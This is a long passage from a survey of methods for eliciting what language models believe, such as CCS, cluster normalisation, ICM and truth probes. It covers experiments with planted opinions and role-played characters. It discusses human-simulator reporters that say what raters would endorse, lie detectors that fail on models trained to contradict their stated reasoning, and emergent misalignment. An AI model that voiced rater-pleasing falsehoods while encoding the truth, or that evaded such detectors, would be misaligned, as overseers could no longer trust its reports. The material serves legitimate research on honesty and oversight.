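The 50/50 test works only if people know the limits of their knowledge. On the Great Wall question, the rater in the table is confident and wrong. A feature tracking that rater's opinion might give "yes" a probability of 0.95, while a feature tracking the model's belief might give it 0.05. Both are equally far from 0.5, so the test can't distinguish them. This case is especially important in feedback training because raters reward false answers when they mistakenly think they can judge them. Raters who admit they don't know have less reason to reward one answer over another.

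Researchers would also need to find questions that the model can answer and people can't. If the model can't answer a question either, its own belief should be near 50/50. Researchers can't check the model's answers, because nobody knows the correct ones, and they can't yet read its beliefs, because that is what the test is meant to do.

CCS also measures confidence poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's degree of belief. Because the confidence loss is designed to rule out probabilities of 0.5, a training set with many questions that humans can't answer will tend to make the search reject a feature that accurately represents "a human wouldn't know", or distort it until it looks certain.

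Canavan and colleagues found the same kind of problem in practice. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as typically liberal or conservative claims, and checked whether each method was less confident about the judgements. Many methods were at least as confident about the judgements as about the mathematics, so high confidence didn't indicate that the model knew a fact. One prompting method classified every liberal answer as correct.

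A human simulator could also be built to look confident. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that first works out how probable a human would consider each possible situation, then picks one and answers as if it were real. If a human viewer would give a 70% chance that the diamond is still in the vault, the reporter would give a definite "yes" in about 70% of similar cases and a definite "no" in the rest. It could make each pick using the predictor's internal state in place of a random number, so the same case would always produce the same answer. This reporter is a theoretical counterexample, and nobody has shown that training produces one, but it means a definite answer can't prove that a reporter has used the predictor's knowledge.

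### How many points of view a model might hold

Farquhar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that only a few features will satisfy the consistency conditions. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions would help a model predict text from the internet, and models can represent a great many features. If each of these viewpoints is reasonably coherent, it will satisfy the same conditions as the model's own belief.

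Adding more conditions may not help much. For example, a researcher could require that a feature never rate "A and B" as more probable than "A". That would rule out crude features such as the animal rule, but a sensible person's beliefs satisfy the condition too. A test of coherence can therefore reveal less about whose beliefs a probe has found as models get better at simulating coherent people.

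The dispute is partly about what it means to represent a viewpoint. Burns's claim was about features that a model computes consistently, whatever the prompt. A model might be able to simulate thousands of people without simulating them all every time it reads a question. Farquhar and colleagues give a reason why representing many viewpoints would be useful, but they don't count how many are active at once. When they used politically loaded statements to look for other people's beliefs, their probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and they couldn't tell which of several explanations was right.

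The number of candidate viewpoints may matter less than how similar they are. Picking one out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, but each bit has to come from a question on which the candidates disagree and whose answer the researcher can check. Two viewpoints that differ only on questions nobody can check are hard to separate, even if they are the only candidates.

Canavan and colleagues tested a version of Burns's plan that used some labels. Their candidates were random probes or principal components, and they gave more weight to those that did well on an easy labelled task, judging which of two numbers was larger. They also tried combining candidates by majority agreement. One combination of principal components avoided the distraction of political leaning in the PolitiFact statements, but it failed on a similar test with comments from news sites. This is evidence against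 these ways of choosing, though the right candidate may have been missing from the set.

### Whether reporting the truth is simpler

A commenter on Burns's essay argued that whether a method uses labels matters less than whether "report the truth" is a simpler policy than "use everything you know to give the answer that minimises the loss". On this view, methods without labels work mostly when a model represents truth in a simple way, for instance as a direction. Methods with labels should then work too, because a probe that reads the truth will be simpler than nearly any probe that calculates which answers would *look* true.

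The commenter thought truth would probably be simpler, at least for models somewhat beyond human ability, but considered the evidence from CCS limited. A model would be expected to have a direction closely related to the answer it was about to give, so matching the model's own answers showed little. Burns accepted much of this but hoped to combine enough properties of truth to identify it uniquely, even if its representation wasn't especially simple.

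An older form of the argument concerns training the model itself. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* compares two policies that correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator. Honesty may be natural for a model to learn, but predicting humans may be natural too, especially if the model's task already requires it.

Feedback training may well be a task of this kind. Suppose that earning approval has led a model to represent what raters like, and that the model also represents what is true. If each is a direction, a linear probe needs the same number of weights to read either one. A preference for simplicity would then rule out elaborate forms of cheating but would not favour truth over endorsement. It would be more helpful in picking out truth if the model had to work out the rater's opinion through a long calculation that left no single direction behind.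 The CCS experiments did not address which of these cases is closer to what happens in trained models.

Training probes on labelled statements doesn't remove the difficulty either. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with Meta's LLaMA, in a version with about 30 billion parameters, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. The statements covered animals, cities, companies and other subjects. At the last layer, the probes correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements that weren't in the training data. On negated scientific statements, such as "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 52.6%.

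These probes had learned something that accompanied truth in simple positive sentences. Adding more negations might fix that, but researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Among these statements, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could be tracking any of these properties.

### What would make a representation a belief

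Levinstein and Herrmann approach the same problem as philosophers. They point out that many properties besides truth satisfy the laws of probability. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

Let *P* be "commonly believed". A probe could track whether a statement *x* is true *and* commonly believed, and its outputs for *x* and the negation of *x* would still add up to 1. However, its output for the negation would not be the probability that the negation is true and commonly believed. Suppose most people think bananas aren't berries. "Bananas are berries" is then true but not commonly believed, and its negation is commonly believed but not true. A probe that applied the same test to both would output 0 for each, which the CCS loss penalises. A probe that tracked only common belief would avoid this penalty as long as most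 people take one side. The loss can therefore penalise some mixtures of truth and opinion without penalising opinion alone.

When they tried CCS themselves on simple statements paired with their negations, they got low losses but accuracies of only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for positive statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of the positive statements were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". This is an instance of the first theorem, with *h* equal to 1 for every question. Subtracting the average of each half should make it hard for a linear probe to find this solution, but the probe that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units and could use patterns that a linear probe can't. The result clearly shows that low loss doesn't imply that a probe tracks truth, but it is a less direct test of the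 linear method that Burns and colleagues used.

Even an accurate probe may not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe can similarly extract correct answers from information that the model never uses as an answer.

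In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein developed this into four criteria, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to a representation of what raters would endorse.

| Criterion | What it requires | How rater endorsement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct verdicts on settled questions that the model should know | Well, because raters are usually right about these |
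| Coherence | Verdicts that respect negation, "and", and changes of wording | About as well as the raters do |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding the verdict that works across subjects | Well, if training covered many subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Well, if the model is a human simulator |

A detailed representation of the rater could therefore do well on all four. Accuracy is supposed to explain the model's success, but if success means the rater's approval, representing the rater accurately explains it at least as well as representing the world accurately.

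The criterion of use can separate the model's representation of truth from its representation of what raters would endorse, given the right task. Herrmann and Levinstein suppose that a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and it chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. To distinguish truth from endorsement, the task would have to be one where acting on the rater's mistake leads to failure, so writing a program that must run would be a better test than writing an essay that must please a reader. Herrmann and Levinstein note that even then, interpreting the result requires some idea of what the model is trying to do, because accurate beliefs are useful for deceiving as well as for informing.

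Later methods have not solved this problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which read activations. All four got better at catching prompted lies as models became more capable, but the activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to contradict beliefs stated in their written reasoning. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

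### Whether a pretrained model has a view of its own

All of these arguments assume that the model has beliefs to find. Bender and colleagues, and also Shanahan, argue that a language model only predicts which words follow which, and so has no use for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Tracking truth could similarly help a model predict words. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between subjects, because accurate beliefs are more useful for some predictions than for others.

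Other sceptics accept that models contain a lot of information but deny that a *pretrained* model has any view of its own. One reader of the work by Farquhar's team argued that next-word prediction produces only simulations of human writers. On this view, it is pointless to search such a model for the direct translator. The closest thing to hidden knowledge would be a kind of pooled human opinion, perhaps in the middle layers, which later layers adjust to suit the particular speaker. Burns similarly suspected that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and that a separate representation of the model's own belief would appear only in more capable models.

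Another reader replied with a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children go to the kitchen expecting to find them, but their father has secretly eaten all the cookies. A good predictor will write that the children find none, so the model needs some representation of how things are in the story, separate from what the children think. It would also be simpler for the model to keep one account of reality and store each speaker's errors as departures from it than to learn a separate world for every speaker. The sceptic conceded that models build such accounts, but doubted that they store facts about the world in a recognisably different way from, say, the accepted facts about vampires.

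Feedback training could change this in two ways. It encourages the model to speak as one consistent assistant, whose opinions might reasonably count as the model's own. The sceptic thought this would only narrow the range of characters, not produce a single mind, and that the range might include an assistant with the opposite of the intended traits. Feedback training also changes which beliefs are useful. If Levinstein and Herrmann are right that models track whatever helps them succeed, ratings should encourage a model to track truth where raters can check the answer and the raters' opinions where they can't. A gap between truth and endorsement might then be partly a result of feedback training, and a pretrained model would be the wrong place to look for it.

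Farquhar's team had hoped to study this. One member said they planned to apply CCS to models trained with reinforcement learning and watch coherent beliefs develop, but ran into problems with CCS first. Their largest model, Chinchilla, had no feedback training.

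## Experiments that plant another opinion, and attempted repairs

The theorems show that a probe for somebody's opinion can have as low a loss as a probe for truth, but they don't show that CCS will find an opinion probe. To test what CCS finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts, including the opinions of a character called Alice, and checked whether the probes tracked the distraction or the correct answer.

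They used three models, none of which had feedback training. T5-11B was one of the models in the original CCS experiments, T5-FLAN-XXL is an instruction-tuned version of it, and Chinchilla-70B is a larger next-word predictor. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that also need no labels: PCA on the differences within contrast pairs, and k-means clustering of those differences into two groups. They also trained a probe with labels to check whether the correct answer was still readable. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

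### Banana and Shed

The first experiment used film reviews. Each question had two versions with the same review, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to both versions of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to both versions of the rest, so the word gave no clue to the sentiment.

On Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS all fell to about 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by their last word, Banana or Shed. The CCS runs, which differed only in their starting points, formed two distinct groups, and in a substantial number of them the probe separated Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy. The probe trained with labels still predicted sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

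As with the animal rule, a probe that detected only the added word would have a high consistency loss. The likely explanation is that Chinchilla's activations have a direction for the *combination* of the two final words, such as this one:

| End of the prompt | Position along the line |
|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | +1 |

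The two versions of every question lie on opposite sides of zero, so a probe along this line can be both consistent and confident. It classifies every Banana review as positive and every Shed review as negative. Normalising doesn't remove the line, because the "positive" versions already average zero, and so do the "negative" ones.

The effect varied with the data and the model. On DBpedia, a dataset for classifying texts by topic, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added word than the other models, though some of its CCS probes still detected it. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is the correct answer.

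### Alice's stated opinion

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and asked for the model's own view. Alice was therefore right about half the time, so the data included both true and false answers that she endorsed, and both true and false answers that she rejected.

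On Chinchilla, the three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. Stating her view once was enough to produce this result on both Chinchilla and T5-11B. On T5-FLAN-XXL, Alice had to give her opinion five times, in emphatic sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive", and even then only some of the CCS probes tracked her view. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. If so, post-training can change which feature is most prominent, and results from models without it may not carry over to a feedback-trained assistant.

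Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether two words matched, so the experiment doesn't establish that they found Alice's belief. When Alice calls a review positive, the "positive" version of the prompt contains the same opinion word twice, and the "negative" version contains two different ones. When she calls it negative, the reverse is true. A probe that outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch therefore reproduces her opinion on every review, even if the model represents nobody's opinion. The Banana result makes this explanation plausible, because those probes had learned an equally meaningless pairing of words.

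A control could settle the matter by separating Alice's opinion from the word used to express it. Researchers would train the probe on the original prompts, then apply it unchanged to sentences like these:

| Sentence in the prompt | If the probe tracks Alice's opinion | If the probe tracks matching words |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice thinks it is positive." | Positive | Positive |
| "Alice denies that it is positive." | Negative | Positive |
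| "Alice says the critic adored the film." | Positive | No clear answer |
| "Alice's mug has the word 'positive' on it." | No clear answer | Positive |

They would also need to check that the model itself can say what Alice thinks in each case. Otherwise a failure on the second row might only mean that the model handles denials badly.

A later experiment by Canavan and colleagues suggests that added opinions are more distracting than many other changes to a text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most of the methods they tested by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

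### Alice's unstated habit

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice choosing topics for three short texts from DBpedia. She answered correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she deliberately chose the wrong topic because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then gave a fourth text, the one being tested, without Alice's answer. The description of Alice was the same in every prompt, so no single word could reveal what her answer would be.

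Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though the same probes did fairly well on the other texts. PCA and k-means mostly chose the correct topic on both kinds of text. Neither T5 model showed the effect seen in Chinchilla's CCS probes. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate with or without Alice's dislike of companies, and T5-11B's mostly learned to distinguish texts about companies from the others.

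This design avoids the problem of matching words but has another weakness. Each prompt in a contrast pair ended with "Alice says" and one of the two choices. If Alice always misclassifies companies, the wrong choice makes that sentence true and is also what a good predictor would expect next. A probe that gave her answer might therefore have been tracking her opinion, the truth of the sentence about her, or the likely output. Ending the prompt with a question about the text's actual topic would help separate these possibilities.

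*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes remained accurate about companies, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The researchers think Chinchilla's greater size most likely explains the difference, because a smaller model may not represent Alice's attitude as clearly.

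Alice's habit did change what the smaller models wrote. It lowered Mistral's accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%, while a PCA probe scored 100% on the same kind of text. This fits the definition of a representational gap, since the activations encoded the right topic while the output often gave the wrong one. But Mistral had been prompted to say what Alice would say, so its wrong answers reflect role-play rather than a tendency to please raters. Some of the errors may also have come from confusion, because accuracy also fell, from 98% to 62%, on texts that Alice would have classified correctly.

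### The Professor prompt

The fourth experiment changed only the instructions. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether proposed answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false. One variation first described a Professor Smith, who had been told to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. Another gave the same instructions without mentioning a professor.

Both variations made the methods, especially PCA and k-means, more accurate on Chinchilla, so the improvement didn't depend on the professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for finding knowledge shouldn't depend on such details, and that researchers have no principled way to choose the best prompt when they don't know the answers.

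Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with a different set of true and false claims, because they considered many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. Their results help to explain the effect:

| Method | Plain prompt (%) | Literal instructions (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The probe trained with labels did equally well on all three prompts, so the instructions don't seem to have added information about truth. They probably made the existing information more prominent, which made it easier to find without labels. The Professor experiment is good evidence that methods that don't use labels are sensitive to the prompt's wording, but weak evidence that they find a character's beliefs.

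### Removing what both versions share

Laurito and colleagues designed a repair for this kind of distraction. Their method, cluster normalisation, sorts the contrast pairs into groups and normalises each group separately before running CCS or PCA.

In the Banana example, the "positive" versions with "Banana" all lie at +1 on the unwanted line. If they form their own group, subtracting the group's average moves them all to 0. The same happens to the other three kinds of prompt, so a probe can no longer use that line to tell prompts apart. The difference between true and false remains because, within each group, "positive" is right for some reviews and wrong for others.

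The method forms the groups without labels by averaging the two activations in each pair, then using a standard clustering algorithm to group similar averages. Averaging cancels whatever differs between the two versions, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana".

The researchers tested this on both random words and Alice's stated opinion. The figures below are for accuracy on the actual sentiment, using Mistral-7B.

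| Method | Random words (%) | Alice's stated opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Probe trained with labels | 94 | 85 |

When the distraction was Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation greatly improved the CCS probes but barely improved the PCA ones. Even without it, only a few of Mistral's CCS probes had tracked her opinion, and most were close to chance on sentiment. The gain may therefore have come mostly from probes that had found neither sentiment nor Alice's opinion. Her opinion was more of a distraction in the other models tested, though less than in the original experiments. On one of them, Phi-2, cluster normalisation made the probes worse.

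A rater's view would be harder to remove than Alice's. Her opinion appeared in both versions of each question, so it remained after averaging. But if a model represents a rater's approval as +1 for the approved version and −1 for the other, every pair averages 0, just as it does for truth. The clustering can't detect either property, and normalising leaves both in place.

Cluster normalisation might remove a rater's view if the model computed the rater's preferred answer before reading "yes" or "no", because both versions would then share that information. But the model might also compute the true answer by that point, and then the method could remove truth as well. Laurito and colleagues note that their method depends on the averages containing no information about truth, and that it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating. It made almost no difference to the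 results with the Professor prompt. Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their datasets and found no reason to change their conclusions.

### Asking for more consistency

Another approach is to require more of the logical behaviour expected of truth. A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began in 2023 with the idea that a true statement should stay true when someone rewords it. Their method, VINC-S, looks for a direction that does well on three measures:

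- Scores vary widely between statements.
- A statement and its negation get opposite scores.
- Paraphrases of the same statement get similar scores.

The method adds these three terms with adjustable weights and can include a fourth that uses labels. It can then solve for the best direction exactly, which avoids the dependence on random starting points that makes CCS erratic.

The team tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues rather than on planted opinions. These models answer truthfully when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on harder ones with Bob's. Averaged over layers, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. The requirement about negations lowered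 performance, and the team described the experimental side of the project as "largely unsuccessful".

Paraphrases could still expose a probe that tracks a rater who is swayed by style. Suppose a rater would give a claim a 90% chance of being true when it sounds confident and 50% when it sounds hesitant. A probe that tracks this rater would give paraphrases of the same claim different probabilities, which the method penalises. But a rater who wrongly believes that people on the Moon could see the Great Wall will probably believe it however someone phrases it, so the method can't penalise a probe for tracking a stable mistake like this one.

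Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS to pairs of opposing statements about sensitive subjects. "Women are effective leaders in many fields" is a safe statement in one pair, and "Women are too emotional to lead" is its harmful counterpart. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe gives four probabilities for each pair. One of the new measures, the contradiction index, estimates how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

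contradiction index = *p*(safe, yes) × *p*(harmful, yes) + *p*(safe, no) × *p*(harmful, no).

If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and "no" the rest each time, the index is about 0.20. If the "yes" probabilities are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77, which indicates a clear contradiction.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied this method to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They emphasise that their aim was to measure a probe's consistency, not to improve its accuracy, so there is no accuracy gain to compare with the other repairs. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had separated safe from harmful statements well, which suggests that those models' representations depended on the negation.

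These statements can't separate truth from endorsement, because the design contains no planted opinion that would make approval conflict with truth. The safe statement about women leaders is true, and most raters would also approve of it. A probe that tracked such a rater's approval might give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for an index of only 0.095.

### Testing features by intervention

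Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, used interventions to look for hidden knowledge. Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features chosen from a very large set. It has three stages:

1. **Locate.** The method compares the features for the correct answer to a question with those for wrong answers, and keeps the ones that differ most. It also picks the layer where copying in the activation from a prompt with the correct answer does most to make the model choose that answer.
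2. **Verify.** It pushes the activation slightly along each of these features and keeps those that make the correct answer more probable.
3. **Elicit.** It adds the remaining features to the activation, with more weight on those that had a larger effect, and records the model's new answer.

Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for CCS, but the six results they list for each method average 83.4% and 74.0%. They also credit CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues.

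A more serious problem is that the first two stages use the correct answer, so the method can't be applied as described to a question whose answer nobody knows. Its accuracy partly measures how well researchers can steer a model towards an answer they already have. If they supplied a rater's preferred answer instead, the same procedure would look for features that promote that answer. The test sets were TruthfulQA, quirky models and 400 scenarios about deceptive behaviour, none of which planted a separate opinion the way the Alice experiments did.

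### Letting the model label a whole dataset

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* takes a different route. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities instead of training a probe on its activations. It therefore produces a set of labels, not a truth direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives each possible set of labels *D* the score

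*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. *P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of log Pr(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, the other labelled examples), where *yᵢ* is the label of example *xᵢ*. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two.

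There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all. The search typically starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it can recover from early mistakes. Researchers then use the labels as examples in a prompt or as training data.

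ICM was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, close to the 92.0% achieved with correct labels. Five annotators shown two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, picked the man's post only 60% of the time. ICM scored 79.7% on this task, compared with 80.5% using correct labels. This is evidence that ICM can recover facts that people often get wrong.

But the annotators may not have shared a pattern of errors that a model could learn. Suppose a model can predict each of ten true labels from the others with a probability of 0.9. The score *P*(*D*), using natural logarithms, is then 10 × log 0.9, or about −1.05. If a rater made one careless error that the model gave a probability of 0.1, the score would fall to about −3.25. If the rater instead held a familiar set of misconceptions, the model might predict each of the rater's ten answers with a probability of 0.9, and the score would again be about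 −1.05. The score therefore penalises careless mistakes but not systematic ones, which are the kind a model can learn from ratings.

ICM also fails when the relevant concept isn't already salient to the model. The researchers created pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. So it is also unlikely to pick up one rater's unusual tastes by accident. Feedback training might make raters' tastes much more salient, but these experiments used models with no post-training.

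ICM can also find preferences when the prompt is about them. On Alpaca, where the task was to predict which of two responses most human judges would consider more helpful and harmless, ICM scored 68%, compared with 65.5% for training on individual human labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to the opinions of specified personas, using Llama 3.1 70B. On the OpinionQA survey questions, ICM's labels led to 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for labels taken from the actual opinions. Coherence can therefore lead to either the truth or a persona's views, depending largely on the prompt.

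None of these tasks planted an opinion that conflicted with the truth. The closest test comes from Canavan and colleagues, who used a method related to ICM that takes less compute. A model labels some examples, then uses those labels as a guide for labelling again. They tested this method with the agreeing character, which made most methods much less accurate.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why results may vary. It shows that ICM, repeated self-labelling and debate between models all optimize the same objective, exactly or approximately, and that success depends on how well the model's initial expectations match the process that produced the data. In preliminary experiments, coherence-based measures tracked truthfulness better than a language model's judgments did. But if feedback training has taught a model to expect the answers raters prefer,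 those answers may also be the most coherent labels.

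## Truth probes on models that are playing a character

Chinchilla's probes tracked Alice's opinion partly because a search without labels finds whatever feature is most prominent. With labelled statements, researchers can fit a probe to settled facts, have the model play a character who believes falsehoods, and check whether the probe starts to score those falsehoods as true. If it does, the model's representation of truth has shifted to match the character's beliefs. Otherwise, the model is voicing the character's opinions while still encoding them as false, which is a representational gap.

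### Making a probe from labelled statements

The usual method comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They ran short statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the full stop. They chose this position after an experiment in which they replaced the activations of the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", one at a time, with those from a true version about Toronto. Replacements at the end of the statement were among those that most changed the model's true-or-false output.

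They then compared difference-in-means with logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best predict the labels. Suppose truth moves an activation horizontally and the topic moves it diagonally:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, topic A | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, topic B | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, topic A | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
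| False, topic B | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so difference-in-means gives (2, 0). Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), which separates the labels perfectly. But adding (2, 0) to the false statement about topic A turns it into the true one, and adding a multiple of (1, −1) cannot do that. Logistic regression therefore classifies the statements better but is a less accurate guide to how the model encodes truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a difference-in-means direction closed 85% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, while a logistic regression direction fitted to the same data closed 33%.

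In the larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as correct or incorrect with over 95% accuracy. The probes weren't just detecting probable text. True negated statements tend to be less probable than false ones. For example, the largest model ranks "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on such data. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using uncontroversial statements.

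*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such a direction might form. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks which kind it is reading can predict the next words better. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. The same reasoning could apply to characters, since a Ptolemaic astronomer's claims also tend to appear together.

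### Where truth directions stop working

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four chat models, using statements that take different numbers of steps to check. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | Negated versions, layers 4–10 | About 0 |
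| Counting which of two cities are in a country | The same task | About 1.0 |
| Counting which of two cities are in a country | Counting among five cities | About 0.6 |
| Counting among five cities | The same task | About 0.75 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | About 0.65 |

In the first row, the probe was almost perfect from layer 8 on statements like those it was trained on, but it ranked negated statements backwards until the middle layers, so results from a single layer can mislead. When the task involved counting, performance dropped as soon as the list reached three cities, although the model needed no new geographical knowledge. Truth directions seem to work best when a model can recall the answer instead of working it out.

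Instructions also affect truth probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the resulting probes pointed in quite different directions from those trained without the added text. Probes trained on arithmetic now transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, which they hadn't done before. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that preceding sentences often moved a probe's output even when they were irrelevant to whether the statement was true. A character prompt is also an instruction, so a change in truth score under role-play doesn't by itself show that the model has changed whether it represents a claim as true.

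### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black dealt with part of this problem in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by comparing claims that are all false. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of these kinds:

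| | The character would endorse | The character would reject |
|---|---|---|
| True today | Facts already accepted at the time | Facts the period rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s |
| False today | Superseded theories, such as an aether that carries light | Invented events and errors already exposed |

The researchers mainly compare falsehoods the character endorses with falsehoods on the same topics that it doesn't endorse. If a truth probe gives both kinds the same score, the character's endorsement isn't affecting the probe.

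The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt hinted at the character without giving a name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training started from a written account of the character's outlook. It trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones, then to describe itself as the character.
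- Emergent misalignment came from training on bad medical advice, which makes some models harmful in unrelated conversations. It involved no historical character and served as a comparison.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained chat model. It identified itself as the character in every test with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only about half the time with the biographical hints, even when given all 32.

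Logistic probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements supplied the truth scores. To compare models, the researchers put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where *s* is the probe's raw score, *F* its average for false statements and *T* its average for true ones. If false statements average −1 and true ones +3, a claim that scores −0.8 has moved 0.05 of the way from false to true.

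The researchers also tested whether the models stood by false claims. They wrote a claim into the model's side of a conversation, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second test asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Shift in truth score | What the shift measures | Claims defended (%) | Later answers consistent with the claim (%) |
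|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise in endorsed falsehoods | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Character training | +0.124 | Rise in endorsed falsehoods beyond that in rejected ones | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise in falsehoods that deny or praise historical atrocities | 56 | 82 |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the models wrote much more than how they scored the claims. When challenged, the models often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak in character. They defended 64.9% of the *true* statements their characters would have accepted, so they weren't simply withdrawing whatever was challenged.

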